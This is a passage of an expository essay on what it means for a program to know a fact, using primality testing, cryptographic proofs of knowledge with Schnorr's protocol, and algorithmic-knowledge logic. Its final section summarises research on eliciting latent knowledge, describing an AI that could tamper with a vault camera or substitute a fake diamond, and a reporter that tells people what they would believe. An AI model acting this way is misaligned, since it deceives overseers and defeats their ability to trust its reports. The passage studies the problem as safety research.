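So far, the fact has been whether the number the agent receives is prime. Christiano's fact is whether 113327 is prime. If E contains only mathematically possible environments, this fact has the value "prime" in all of them. Every conditional policy is then the policy chosen for "prime", which is already in P, so every agent counts as knowing that 113327 is prime. The amendment does not help, because no agent can pass if F includes "composite", a value that no environment has, and every agent passes if F contains only "prime", since there are no two values to tell apart.

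If we added environments where 113327 is composite, we would have to decide what TRIAL returns in them, because a policy has to specify an action in every environment. The same question arose for impossible worlds.

The definition of P also depends on the word "could", and Garrabrant writes that he does not know what it means here. He finds it annoying that his definition ties knowledge to something as confusing as free will, but suspects that this is necessary. On a strict reading of "could", a fixed program has only one possible policy. If "could" also covers what the program would do after someone rewrote its code, P contains every policy, and TRIAL and CONSTANT know the same things.

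A reply in the discussion suggests an intermediate reading, in which the environments are the agent's own picture of the world and the agent "could" do whatever some underlying proof process cannot rule out. An environment where 113327 is composite would then stay in E until that process refuted it. This is close to Collin's idea of scenarios that a person has not yet ruled out, and it also requires an account of what counts as ruling something out. TRIAL does not search for proofs, so this reading would have to specify a proof process for it.

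### Obtaining a secret by running the machine

Cryptographers need to know whether a machine has a particular piece of information. For example, a computer may let Alice log in only if she shows that she knows a secret, and she wants to show this without revealing the secret. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *proofs of knowledge* in the 1980s but did not define them formally. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, gave a definition that corrected earlier attempts.

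A *prover* exchanges messages with a *verifier*, which then accepts or rejects. The prover knows a secret if an efficient program, called an *extractor*, can obtain it by running the prover on messages the extractor chooses. The idea is that a machine knows whatever someone could easily modify it to output.

A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how this works. A toy version uses the remainders of powers of 2 on division by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2048 = 89 × 23 + 1, so adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent doesn't change the remainder. The prover's secret is the exponent 7. The public information is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

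1. The prover picks a random exponent, called a nonce, which here is 5. It sends 9, the remainder of 2⁵ = 32.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, such as 3.
3. The prover works out 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends 4, the remainder on division by 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder on division by 23. Both leave 16, so it accepts.

A verifier that doesn't know the nonce cannot work back from the response 4 to the secret 7. An extractor can, because it can return the prover to an earlier state. It saves the prover's state just after the prover sends 9, sends the challenge 3, and receives 4. Then it restores the saved state and sends 8 instead. The prover still has the same nonce, so it works out 5 + 8 × 7 = 61 and sends 6, the remainder on division by 11. Between the two runs, the challenge went up by 5 and the response by 2, so five times the secret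 must leave remainder 2 on division by 11. Of the numbers from 0 to 10, only 7 satisfies this, since 5 × 7 = 35 = 3 × 11 + 2.

Rewinding the machine like this tests the counterfactual that if the challenge had been 8, the prover would have sent 6. 8 is a possible challenge that anyone with the machine can send, so nobody has to suppose that 2⁷ leaves a different remainder.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

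A cheat who doesn't know the secret can sometimes pass by guessing the challenge. If she expects 3, she can send 4 at the start and respond with 1, because 2¹ and 4 × 13³ both leave remainder 2. If she could also respond correctly to a second challenge after sending the same 4, she could work out the secret. Without it, she passes about one time in 11.

Bellare and Goldreich allow for such luck with a quantity κ, the *knowledge error*, which is 1/11 here. Let x be the public information, |x| its length, and p(x) the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. Whenever p(x) is greater than κ(x), the extractor must find the secret, and the average number of steps it takes must be at most

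|x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x))

for some constant c. A prover that only just does better than guessing may therefore take a long time to yield its secret. Running the protocol several times in a row reduces the error, to roughly 1/121 after two runs. The same extractor has to work for every prover and every x. Without that requirement, an extractor for a single x could simply have the secret written into its code.

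Earlier definitions required nothing of the extractor when the prover convinced the verifier only rarely. This left a gap in proofs that a conversation reveals nothing new. Suppose a prover wants to show that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels, and asks which one it started from. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell; otherwise it can only guess. But a dishonest verifier could send a network whose origin it doesn't know, and learn something from the answer. The prover therefore answers only after the verifier has proved that it knows the origin. Guaranteeing that the answer reveals nothing requires a definition of "knows" that also covers verifiers who only rarely convince the prover.

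Christiano's supervisor similarly needs to be sure of having whatever information the supervised computation has.

### Facts that need no extracting

In the toy version, anyone can find the secret by trying eleven exponents. An extractor could do that without running the prover, so any object, even a rock, would count as knowing the secret. Real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to find the secret fast enough on an ordinary computer.

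The algorithm of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena tests primality efficiently even for large numbers, so an extractor can run it and ignore the machine. By this definition, every machine, including CONSTANT, knows whether a number is prime. This is not a problem in cryptography, where a message gives nothing away if the receiver could easily have worked out its contents. But it means extraction cannot distinguish TRIAL from CONSTANT.

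Extraction works better if the thing known is a particular kind of proof. In 1975, Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime p has a short proof of its primality that uses the prime factors of p − 1. Nobody knows an efficient way to find those factors for large primes, so a machine that can supply such a proof has something an extractor could not easily produce alone. TRIAL returns only 1, so it does not supply such a proof.

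Bellare and Goldreich intended to define the knowledge that a prover *demonstrates*, not everything it knows. They therefore don't give the extractor the prover's private input or coin tosses. A program might find a factor of a huge number but print only "composite". The factor may have been in its memory, but an extractor has no obvious way to get it from the output.

The 1992 definition lets the prover have unlimited computing power, though some earlier authors thought it meaningless to speak of what such a machine knows. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* later required the extractor to finish within a fixed time limit on every run, whereas the 1992 definition limited only its average time.

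### Algorithms that answer "Yes"

A machine may also need to act on its own knowledge, which requires it to compute what it knows. In the standard model of epistemic logic, everyone knows that 113327 is prime. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) calls this kind of knowledge *implicit* and adds an explicit kind. It gives each agent some data and an algorithm that takes the data and a statement as input and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of the statement if the output is "Yes". "No" means that the agent doesn't know the statement to be true, and "?" means that the algorithm can't determine whether the agent knows it.

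An agent can therefore know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing their consequences. Similarly, if two people receive the same encrypted message and only one has the key, both implicitly know the original text because the encrypted text determines it, but only the one with the key can compute it.

Halpern and colleagues discuss an algorithm very like CONSTANT. They consider two algorithms, one that always answers "Yes" and one that always answers "No". One of the two must be right about whether an agent knows a given statement, and the agent could run either, but Halpern and colleagues would not say that the agent can compute the answer unless it knows which to use. They therefore make the algorithm part of the agent's state, so that only the algorithm the agent actually has counts. An agent may still have the one that always answers "Yes", and they accept that algorithmic knowledge,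 as defined, is really a kind of belief.

To get from belief to knowledge, they require the algorithm to be *sound*. In every situation where the agent uses it, and for every statement, it must answer "Yes" only if the agent implicitly knows the statement, and "No" only if it doesn't. Each test program can serve as an algorithm for statements of the form "n is prime", with 1 as "Yes" and 0 as "No":

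| Program | Sound? | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TRIAL | Yes | Knows |
| Returns 1 on 113327, otherwise runs TRIAL | Yes | Does not know |
| TABLE, up to a million | Depends on what counts as data | Disputed |
| FERMAT | No, because of 341 | Very probably knows |
| LASTDIGIT | No, because of 9 and many others | Has weak evidence |
| CONSTANT | No, because of every composite | Does not know |

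For mathematical statements, soundness means never being wrong, so the program with the special case passes and FERMAT gets the same verdict as CONSTANT. TABLE is sound if its list is part of the algorithm. If the list is data, the algorithm is "answer 'Yes' if the number is on the list", which has to be right for every list the agent might have had, so TABLE is unsound if one of those lists might contain a misprint. Halpern and colleagues observe that a decryption key can likewise count as data or as part of the algorithm, and that the right choice depends on the application.

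*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extended the framework to algorithms that toss coins. It gives the algorithm the results of the tosses as an extra input, which makes it deterministic, and puts a probability distribution over the possible results. If such an algorithm is occasionally wrong, its "Yes" is evidence for the statement, and how probable the statement becomes depends on how probable it was before.

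The Miller–Rabin primality test illustrates this. It refines FERMAT and uses a random number in place of 2. Primes always pass, and any given composite passes at most a quarter of the time. If 8.6% of the candidates are prime, a number that passes one round may have only a 27% chance of being prime, but after ten rounds the chance is above 99.99%. This limit on errors holds for every composite, whereas FERMAT gets 341 wrong every time. However, the limit still comes from a theorem about composites, and 113327 is prime.

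### Knowledge that a model does not report

If a program has the answer in its memory but prints something else, neither its output nor an extractor that relies on its output is much help in finding that answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem for AI systems. It describes an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly after such actions, the model apparently has to know about the fake or the tampering.

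A natural approach is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the model's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but two different reporters would do equally well on these. One translates the model's calculations into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of favouring the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complex or slow, and found a counterexample to each. For instance, a very large model might be so hard to translate that imitating a person would be simpler.

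There is now a proof that training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers, even if the feedback is perfect. Researchers have also studied the problem experimentally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the language-model research group EleutherAI, describes the most common approach as some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

The 2021 report doesn't define "knows". It suggests that progress is possible without a definition as long as the failures found are clear-cut, and that a definition is unlikely to come before the problem is solved. It lists signs that together would strongly suggest that a model knew better than it said. The question should be about something definite in the world, such as where the diamond is. Some feature of the model's calculation should be reliably correlated with the diamond's position, and that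 correlation should be the reason the model predicts well. On the particular input, the model's predictions should also be much more accurate in the real world than they would be if its stated answer were right.

These signs also rely on counterfactuals, but for a diamond the counterfactuals are ordinary, because a thief really could have taken it. For a network trained to recognise primes, researchers could check most of the signs by looking for a feature that separates primes from composites over many inputs. The last sign, however, concerns a single input. If the network wrongly reported that 113327 was composite, researchers would have to ask how accurate its predictions would have been if it had been right.
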